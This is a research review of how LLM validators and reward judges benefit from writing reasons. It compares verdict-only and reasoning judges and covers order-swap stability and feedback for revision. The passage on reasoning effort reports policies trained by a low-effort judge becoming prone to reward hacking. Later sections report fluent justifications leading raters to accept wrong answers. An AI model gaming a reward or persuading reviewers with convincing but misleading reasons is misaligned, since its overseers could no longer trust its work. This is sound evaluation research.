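By 2025, researchers had largely moved from imitating written reasons to reinforcement learning. Most of their papers compare a new judge with other published judges, which differ in data, size and base model. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a much better control. It trained a second set of models, called DirectJudge, from the same base models and on the same preference data, but to give a verdict with no reasoning. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

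| Category | 7B: verdict only | 7B: reasoning | 7B: reasoning, 16 votes | 32B: verdict only | 32B: reasoning | 32B: reasoning, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 92.1% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
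| Average | 80.2% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit is in the Reasoning category. Averaged over the other three categories, the reasoning models scored slightly lower than the verdict-only models at both sizes. The 7B model lost 4.8 points on Safety (95% interval roughly 1 to 9), which is probably too much to be due to chance in which test items were chosen. The 32B model's loss on Chat Hard could be due to chance. For the 7B model, voting raised the average score more (2.6 points) than reasoning did (2.0).

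On a separate test with human labels for qualities such as clarity and formality, reasoning raised agreement from 70.3% to 72.9% for the 7B model and from 76.7% to 78.8% for the 32B model.

One weakness of the control is that the base models were already reasoning models, so training had to suppress reasoning in DirectJudge but could build on it in the reasoning judge. A verdict-only judge trained from a non-reasoning model might have done better.

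*JudgeLRM* (2025) found a similar pattern across subjects. It compared a 7B judge trained by reinforcement learning with one trained on the same kind of base model by imitating examples. It then plotted the first judge's gain over the second in each domain against the share of tasks that need reasoning. The fitted line implies a gain of about 9 points in F1 (which combines precision and recall) where half the tasks need reasoning, and a loss of about one point where none do. The labels came from another model, so these scores measure agreement with that model. *StepWiser* (2025) trained a judge to check the individual steps of a solution, and reports that reasoning during the check and reinforcement learning both contributed to its results.

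Chen and colleagues provide the other useful control by training Qwen2.5-32B either on labels alone or on reasons and verdicts. They used either about 9,000 examples or the full dataset, which is roughly ten times as large. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors despite differences in style, and RMB is another collection of preference pairs.

| Training | Examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
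|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 9,000 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.8 |
| Written reasons | 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.1 |
| Labels only | Full | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Written reasons, then labels only | Full | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Written reasons, then reinforcement learning | Full | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Reasons made hardly any difference on RewardBench but added 5 to 7 points on RMB. If a developer tested on only one of these benchmarks, the choice of benchmark would determine whether they concluded that reasons are worth the effort.

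The model in the fourth row was trained first on written reasons and then on verdicts alone. It scored only 0.4 points higher on average than the model trained without reasons. So learning from reasons seems to help little unless the validator also writes them when it is used. But the second stage of training may have erased what the model learned in the first.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable when it didn't start from written reasons. In a run with a 14B model, the reward rose for most of training and then dropped sharply near the end, whereas training that began with written reasons stayed smooth. On RewardBench, the 32B model scored 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 90.9% when it learned from labels. Adding instructions to write a rubric or solve the problem first, depending on the type of task, raised the reinforcement learning score to 90.8%.

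Chen and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped. They trained a 14B model with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, using the same limit in training and testing, and average performance improved as the limit rose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges trained from Qwen3-8B performed better at higher reasoning effort. However, the low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples and the medium-effort one about 165,000, so reasoning effort may not explain all of the difference between them. The researchers then used the judges to train other models. Those trained with the low-effort judge earned high scores sooner but were more prone to reward hacking, which means raising their scores without doing better work.

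### Do reasons reduce the number of examples needed?

A label carries very little information, so one written reason might teach a validator as much as many labels. Researchers can test this by training the same base model with and without reasons on several amounts of data, but few have. The two most complete learning curves come from models that are not quite validators in this report's sense.

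Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, trained models that output a score and no text. In one version, the model read a critique of each answer, written by a separate LLM, before scoring it. Across training sets of 5,000 to 200,000 pairs, critiques helped less as the set grew. Ye and colleagues estimate that one high-quality critique is equivalent to about 40 ordinary preference pairs. But the model also received the separate LLM's critique of every answer during testing, so the estimate doesn't show how much a validator would learn from reasons if it had to write its own.

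Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained models to write better replies, not to judge them. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Just and colleagues added a term that trains the same model to explain each preference:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log p_\theta(r \mid x,\ \text{preferred reply},\ \text{rejected reply})$$

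The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the explanations count. A 7B model was trained on 1,000 to 12,000 pairs, and GPT-4o compared its replies with those it gave before preference training. On one dataset, the model trained with ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win around 60% of the comparisons. With explanations, it reached that level with 3,000 pairs and passed 66% with more. On the other dataset, the model trained with ordinary DPO got worse as the data grew, probably because the preferred replies were longer and it learned to write at length. Explanations may have made it clearer what people had liked about those replies.

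Chen and colleagues' results show how much reasons helped a real validator at two training set sizes. Reasons improved the average score by 2.3 points with 9,000 examples and by 3.8 with the full dataset, so here the gap did not narrow with more data. However, the reasoning model trained on the full dataset also had reinforcement learning, while the one trained on 9,000 examples did not. Training on 9,000 examples with written reasons gave a better average than training on ten times as many labels alone, although the larger set of labels did better on RewardBench by 1.9 points.

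All of these experiments matched the number of examples, but not tokens or computation. An example with 300 tokens of reasons is more expensive to produce and train on than one with a single-token label. Reinforcement learning is more expensive still, because the model writes several full attempts at every item. A developer with a fixed budget could often afford many more labels instead, and no published curve shows which would be the better use of the money.

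The experiments also report one result per condition, with no measure of how much it would vary across random seeds. This variation could be considerable, since Ye and colleagues found their smallest model so sensitive to training settings that they tuned its learning rate separately for each source of critiques. Without repeated training runs, differences of one or two points are weak evidence about whether reasons helped. The evidence that reasons reduce the number of labelled examples needed is promising but limited.

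### When labels are enough

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) chose to train a verifier on verdicts alone, without reasons. The verifier compares an answer with an expert's reference answer, in subjects from medicine to law. The researchers collected 160,000 verdicts, each a 0 or a 1, from the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B and trained a 7B model to reproduce them. They then used this verifier's verdict probabilities as rewards to train another 7B model to answer questions in these subjects. That model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and a 32B reasoning model on free-form questions.

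This evidence is indirect because Su and colleagues did not train a version with reasons for comparison. But it fits the results from Humanity's Last Exam, where extra reasoning effort made almost no difference to validators that already had the correct answer. Two strong general models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, also agreed closely on these checks, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86. Reasons may add little when different models already usually reach the same verdict from a reference answer.

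Training on labels alone can also produce high scores on a familiar benchmark. Skywork-Reward, a 27B model that outputs only a number, scored 94.3% on RewardBench, higher than any of the reasoning judges *Reward Reasoning Model* compared it with. On pairs of answers to difficult maths, science and general knowledge questions, one correct and one incorrect, it scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. The 32B reasoning judge scored 80.7% on the same pairs. The two models had different training data and base models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to reasons. Still, a high score on one benchmark isn't enough to show that labels are sufficient.

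### What wrong reasons do

Just and colleagues tested the effect of bad reasons by training models on correct preference labels with corrupted explanations. In one experiment, they shuffled the explanations so that each preference was paired with the explanation of a different one. This model won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the correct explanations. In another, they reversed the meaning of each explanation, and the model won 10%. Shuffling probably did more damage because it taught the model to write text unrelated to the prompt, which is easy to notice in a reply. A validator trained on shuffled reasons might still give sensible verdicts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to validators.

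The critiques in Ye and colleagues' experiment varied in quality because six different LLMs had written them. These are average RewardBench scores after training on 5,000 pairs, calculated from the four category scores:

| Model being trained | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 49.7% | 47.0% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5% | 57.3% | 68.0% |
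| Command R 35B, already tuned | 69.5% | 61.2% | 70.4% |

Good critiques raised the two base models' scores by 8 to 12 points. For Command R, which had already been through further training, critiques from five of the six sources lowered the scores. Those from the sixth, GPT-4 Turbo, raised them by less than a point. Command R's own critiques lowered its average to 65.8%. On a second benchmark, critiques from every source lowered its accuracy by at least 8 points. A capable validator can evidently lose accuracy by relying on mediocre reasons, including its own.

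These weak critiques came from weak or untrained critics. Reinforcement learning can create a subtler problem, because it rewards any reasons that lead to the right verdict. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Their trained judge prefers the right answer and explains that the other lists symptoms that are not typical of the disease, such as vision loss. But sickle-cell disease is known to damage sight, because sickled blood cells can block vessels in the retina. The verdict matches the label, so training would have rewarded this mistaken reason too.

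Two papers from 2026 try to fix this by rewarding the reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons agree with human ones, so a right verdict with poor reasons gets little reward. This worked better than rewarding the verdict alone, with everything else in the training unchanged. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to write good reasons but give verdicts that contradicted them, which is further evidence that a verdict need not follow from the reasons before it.

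Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 preference pairs. They used those to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover and marks each one as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If the numbers of such points are $m$, $u$ and $e$, the critique's score and the total reward are

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda q & \text{right verdict} \\ 0 & \text{wrong verdict} \\ -1 & \text{unusable format} \end{cases}$$

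where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critique. Suppose the list has four points and the validator covers three correctly. If it leaves out the fourth, $q$ is 0.86, and if it gets the fourth wrong, $q$ is 0.75. Saying nothing therefore costs less than saying something false. A wrong verdict earns no credit for its critique, which prevents the model from collecting rewards for good prose while choosing the wrong answer.

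With both base models tested, the validator trained this way did better on all seven benchmarks than one rewarded only for right verdicts. So the quality of the reasons seems to matter even when the goal is accuracy. But all the versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote critiques, so the experiment compares better reasons with worse ones and doesn't show whether a validator trained to write no critiques would have done as well.

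### Training for stability

Nearly all of this work aimed at accuracy, but Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, also trained for stability. They made 22,000 preference pairs without human labels, for example by having a model answer a distorted version of a user's request and treating that answer as the worse one. In the basic version, the judge received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In the consistency version, it received the reward only if its verdicts were correct for both orders of the two answers. The table shows results for 8B models on pairs with one provably correct answer. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

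| Model | Accuracy, average of both orders | Right in both orders | Verdict reversed | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Rewarded for each right verdict | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

The consistency reward reduced reversals by 8 points but left accuracy about the same. The judge became consistently right on some of the pairs where swapping the answers had changed its verdict, and consistently wrong on others. Its verdicts are therefore steadier, but swapping the answers no longer reveals some of its errors.

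Whitehouse and colleagues got a better result by training a judge to score one answer at a time, which makes the order of the answers irrelevant. It scored the correct answer higher in 53.8% of pairs and gave equal scores in 9.4%. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the first figure to 60.7%. Every version of J1 reasons before its verdict, so these results compare rewards and formats. Without a verdict-only control, they can't show what the reasoning contributed.

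The same limitation applies to the broadest comparison of trained judges and stability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* ran its order-swap test on six fine-tuned judges and the models they came from. These are the shares of hard comparisons on which each was inconsistent:

| Base model | Before training | Trained judge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | M-Prometheus-3B | 0.490 |
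| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | JudgeLRM-3B | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.815 | M-Prometheus-7B | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.815 | JudgeLRM-7B | 0.643 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.765 | Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.440 |

Five of the six judges became more stable, but they started out very unstable. A validator that chose at random would be inconsistent on half of the pairs. Qwen2.5 7B's inconsistency rate of 0.815 is far worse than that, which suggests a strong preference for one position, and M-Prometheus-7B improved only to about chance level. Much of the improvement may have come from reducing a simple position bias, which training on labels alone could also have done.

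JudgeLRM-3B was the only judge that became less stable. Its inconsistency rose from 0.758 to 0.909 on factual questions but fell slightly on maths and safety. The larger JudgeLRM-7B improved most on safety, where its inconsistency fell from 0.840 to 0.502, and on maths, where it fell from 0.712 to 0.404. The researchers suspect that biases in the training data caused the 3B model's decline, and that noisy examples mislead smaller models more easily.

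None of this isolates the effect of reasons. Each judge differs from its base model in its training examples, labels and method, as well as in any practice at writing reasons. The test's standard prompt also asks for an explanation, so the base models were probably giving reasons too. To measure how training on reasons affects stability, someone would have to train a second M-Prometheus on the same examples and labels without the reasons, then run both models through the same test.

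## Passing reasons on as feedback

Reasons can also affect results without retraining, when another model reads them. A validator that rejects the chatbot's reply about the interest rate can send back its reasons to help the chatbot write a better one. A developer can also give reasons to the validator, by putting past cases with corrected verdicts and explanations in its prompt, or by showing it the reasoning behind the answer it has to check. These uses need separate evidence, because giving reasons to the chatbot is meant to improve its reply, while giving them to the validator is meant to improve its verdict.

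### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether reasons help a model revise its work, an experimenter has to start from the same rejected draft and change only the feedback:

| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Please answer the question again. |
| Verdict only | Your reply was unsupported. Please try again. |
| Verdict with the reason | Your reply was unsupported. The document has 4.5%, not 5%. Please try again. |
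| Verdict with a wrong or irrelevant reason | Your reply was unsupported. It did not name the branch. Please try again. |

The baseline is a plain retry, because a model that tries again will sometimes succeed by luck. Giving the model a wrong reason tests whether a real reason helps because of its content or because any criticism makes the model revise more.

The explained rejection in the table contains the right rate, so the chatbot can copy it. That is fine for a developer who wants a correct reply. But many experiments give the critic an answer key, which a validator in ordinary use doesn't have, so their results can overstate how much a validator's reasons would help.

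Better revisions are also no evidence that the validator's verdicts have improved. Let $A$ be the share of replies that are right at first, and TPR and FPR the validator's true and false positive rates. If revision repairs a share $r$ of the flagged wrong replies and spoils a share $s$ of the flagged right ones, final accuracy is

$$A' = A + (1-A)\times\text{TPR}\times r - A\times\text{FPR}\times s$$

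Suppose 80% of a chatbot's first replies are right, and the validator sends back half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. If the chatbot corrects 40% of the wrong replies it gets back and makes 30% of the right ones wrong, accuracy rises to 81.6%. If clear reasons raise the correction rate to 80% and nothing else changes, including the verdicts, accuracy rises to 85.6%.

### Does the reviser need to know why?

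Madaan and colleagues popularized this kind of loop in *Self-Refine* (2023), where one model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it. They compared specific feedback with generic feedback (such as a request to make the code more efficient) and with no feedback, and specific feedback worked best on all three tasks. A generic request isn't a verdict, though, so this comparison can't show whether telling a model why its answer failed helps more than telling it only that the answer failed. Later research on reasoning problems, cited in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), found that self-correction without outside feedback failed to improve answers.

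*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared feedback with and without reasons. After each wrong answer, a model either learned only that it was wrong or read a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution. The model could try again for up to 10 rounds. On AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems), Llama 4 Maverick reached 46.7% with verdicts alone and 73.3% with critiques. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), it reached 85.9% with verdicts alone and 96.5% with critiques.

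The smaller gap on GPQA may be due to its multiple-choice format. With four options, a model that never repeats a rejected choice will find the right one by its fourth attempt, so even feedback that says only "wrong" reveals a lot about the answer. The critiques also revealed a lot, because Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer but left the intermediate steps, which could lead the model close to it.

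In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. They asked a trained model to revise its attempts at maths problems it had failed four times, giving it one of three kinds of feedback. The table shows the share of problems it then solved at least once.

| Model | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" plus the right answer | Step-by-step critique |
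|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |

Surprisingly, giving the model the right answer hardly helped, even though it could have copied it. So the final answer alone can't account for the effect of the critiques. But GPT-4o wrote the critiques, and the example in the paper gives the correct method as well as the final answer, so a small model may have benefited mainly from reading a stronger model's solution. There was also no retry without feedback for comparison, so some of the successes after the model was told only "incorrect" may have been luck.

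*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full comparison. Five models each attempted 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge, and each task had a list of criteria for a good answer. The study measured how many of the criteria missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one.

| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
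| Earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

An explanation therefore helped no more than a fresh attempt unless its writer knew the criteria. Many validators, like the uninformed critic, don't have the criteria. If a developer has a detailed list of them, giving it to the critic will probably help far more than asking for a longer explanation. Some of the criteria were hard to guess. In one task, a strength coach for women had to refuse a request from a player on a men's team and give the user's gender as the reason. Even after feedback pointed this out, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept rewording its refusal and failed all five attempts.

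In programming, some models needed only the verdict to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate within five attempts was 17 to 26 points higher when it was told that its code had failed than when the attempts were independent. Yen and colleagues suggest that the model could identify its errors without being given reasons. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the verdict changed the result by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged in 48% of its revisions.

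None of these experiments gave the reviser a wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in critiques, which destabilized training and lowered performance, but they used the critiques for training rather than to guide a reviser.

### Spoiled answers and extra rounds

The maths and coding experiments stop as soon as an answer is right, so they can't measure how often feedback spoils a correct answer. Ordinary validators sometimes reject correct work, and revisions can make work worse even when the criticism is fair. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. Many of the revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous draft had met.

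Revising a good translation in response to feedback can make it worse. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven open models translated parliamentary sentences, received a score and comments from an evaluator, and revised every translation. Average quality, measured automatically, fell from 83.46 to 82.13. When models revised a sample of 2,700 translations without feedback, quality rose by 0.39 points, so revising with feedback did worse than revising without it.

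Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the comments in a short and a detailed version, keeping the score, main issue and recommendation the same. Quality was 83.30 with the short version and 80.67 with the detailed one, and the short version did better for every translator in every language pair. Rewriting may account for part of the loss, since even rewrites that stayed close to the original wording lowered quality by 1.87 points. But when the evaluators wrote short or detailed comments directly, the short ones still led by 1.15 points. Even the short comments gave a reason, and there was no score-only version, so the experiment shows that extra detail can hurt but not that giving reasons does. The averages also don't show what share of good translations got worse.

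Revising a reply without feedback can compete with revising it with feedback in conversation too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge model preferred revisions guided by users' feedback to the original replies, but it preferred unguided revisions to some of the guided ones. Feedback did better on another of the paper's measures.

There is only modest evidence that writing a self-critique helps a model revise its work. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared revision with and without a written self-critique. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the critique raised accuracy from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 maths problems and added about two correct answers on each of two smaller sets.

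Each further round of feedback tends to help less, and how quickly the gains shrink depends on the model and the feedback. Jiang and colleagues saw most of the improvement within two to four rounds. After 10 rounds, most of Claude 3.7's remaining errors came from failing to use clear feedback, according to a classifier that agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. In *Seq@K*, Gemini 3 Flash went from solving 3% of the specialist tasks to 27%, with 86% of the gain on the first retry. Claude Opus 4.7 went from none to 50%, made only a third of its gain on the first retry, and solved one more task on the fifth attempt. The two models had different critics, which may partly explain the difference. In long exchanges, success also depends on what the reviser can see. Replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success on a set of health questions by 14.4 points.

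We still don't know whether explained feedback makes the final result more repeatable. Yen and colleagues ran each coding experiment three times but averaged the runs before calculating their margins of error, and Jiang and colleagues ran the Llama models at a temperature of 0.

### Corrected examples in the validator's prompt

A developer who finds a validator's mistakes can add the corrected cases to its prompt. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) added, for each label, one or more examples that human evaluators had agreed on. This barely improved agreement with people, with a few exceptions such as Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement on the fluency of summaries, which rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. The paper suggests that long prompts may have made the instructions harder to follow.

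Those examples had labels, and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) also gave validators a legal expert's explanations, in both their original brief form and a polished one. In almost every setup, the validators reached "fair" agreement with the expert on whether a rationale was sufficient, but with only 30 documents the margins of error were too wide for a firm conclusion.

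A test of adding reasons to examples could easily mislead, because the examples' labels can shift verdicts by themselves. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the validator accepted so many more answers that measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, without improving its agreement with people. An equal skew towards rejections had little effect. Anyone correcting an overly strict validator risks skewing the examples towards acceptances, since all the corrections will be acceptances. The paper recommends balancing the labels and averaging over at least four different draws of examples.

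No published experiment seems to have given a validator the same corrected examples with and without reasons. Such an experiment would also need a third condition, in which each example is paired with the reason for a different example, and it should vary the number of examples. For now, the belief that corrections with reasons teach a validator more than labels alone is based on an analogy with training.

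### Showing a validator the reasoning behind an answer

Validators often see an answer together with the reasoning that led to it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured the effect by having ten models judge answers with and without that reasoning. The models gave their verdicts without writing reasons of their own. These results are for Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, 23.2% of which it got right. The error rates and balanced accuracy are calculated from the published shares of all items.

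| Validator | Wrong answers accepted: answer only / with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only / with reasoning | Balanced accuracy: answer only / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% / 85.7% | 15.5% / 4.3% | 67.4% / 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% / 28.6% | 11.2% / 17.2% | 79.2% / 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1% / 23.4% | 8.6% / 25.0% | 73.2% / 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% / 7.6% | 9.5% / 44.0% | 80.9% / 74.2% |

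Tu and colleagues conclude that weak validators are easily misled, while strong ones can partly use the reasoning as evidence. They are clearly right about weak validators, but whether strong ones benefit depends on the measure. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because it rejected far more answers in a collection where most answers were wrong. It also rejected 44% of the right answers, and its balanced accuracy fell. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the improvement was small.

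An easy test set can hide the opposite problem, a validator accepting too many wrong answers. On school maths problems, where 94% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a validator from 75.2% to 94.6%. A validator that approved every answer would have scored 94.0%. The share of wrong answers Qwen3-8B accepted rose from 40% to 87%, although there were only 30 wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every validator, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

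The same study includes something close to an irrelevant-reason control. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. These were a fair reason to doubt the reasoning, but the answers stayed the same, so they had no bearing on whether the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate still fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, about what it had been without any reasoning, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers in this test were right, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones. Making all four statements false lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o's was slightly higher than with the true statements, at 23.4%. The same statements had less effect at the end of the reasoning.

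Other explanations in the prompt can also change how a validator scores the one in front of it. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had four models explain why one sentence might support, contradict or leave open another. Each model then scored the validity of its own explanations from 0 to 1. When it saw one explanation at a time, the average score was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on the model. When it saw all of its explanations for an item together, the averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.73, and the scores spread out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and the standard deviation rose from 0.13 to 0.31. (This is the spread across explanations, not across repeated runs.)

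With a pass mark of 0.7, many explanations would therefore pass when scored alone but fail when scored alongside others. Seeing the alternatives may make a validator more discerning, but the lower scores don't prove it. Smaller models may have handled the longer prompts poorly, since these averaged about 42 explanations per item when all four models' explanations were included. Zuo and colleagues did find that, up to a pass mark of about 0.8, discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the remaining labels closer to those of 100 human annotators.

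### Informing or persuading

Reasons inform a reader if they make it more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but they can also merely persuade it to accept any answer, right or wrong. Models can produce persuasive reasons for almost any conclusion. In *EVADE*, the models were free to decline to explain a label, but three of the four wrote explanations for all three possible labels on practically every item, while human experts explained 1.76 labels on average.

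Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, built a measure around this distinction. A rater first judges each answer without the justification, which sorts the answers into four groups. The measure is the average accuracy of verdicts given with the justification across those groups:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}}\right)$$

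As with balanced accuracy, a rater who accepts everything scores only 0.5.

Nineteen students and three small commercial models rated answers to 40 competition maths problems. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Rater | Answer only | Answer and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, direct verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

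The students' small decline could easily be chance. They gave about 150 ratings in each condition, so the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −11 to 6 points. The models' 30-point gain is less impressive than it looks because Zhu and colleagues had chosen the problems so that direct model verdicts would be right on about half of them. Letting the models reason briefly for themselves helped just as much as showing them the justification. Doing both added another 6 points, so the justifications contained some information the models had not worked out.

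Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on how informative their justifications were, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Training on human preferences may contribute. After one model's supervised training, raters who read its justifications caught 71.7% of the wrong school maths answers they had accepted without one. This fell to 60.2% after preference training, perhaps because the remaining mistakes came with more fluent explanations.

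Rewriting justifications to be simpler, more structured or more professional did not reliably help raters, and making the least confident ones sound uncertain usually raised the measure by less than 0.02. Adding new information helped more. On maths problems, comparing the solution with alternatives and pointing out disagreements raised the measure by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, this comparison gave no consistent benefit, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the measure by 0.03 to 0.09.
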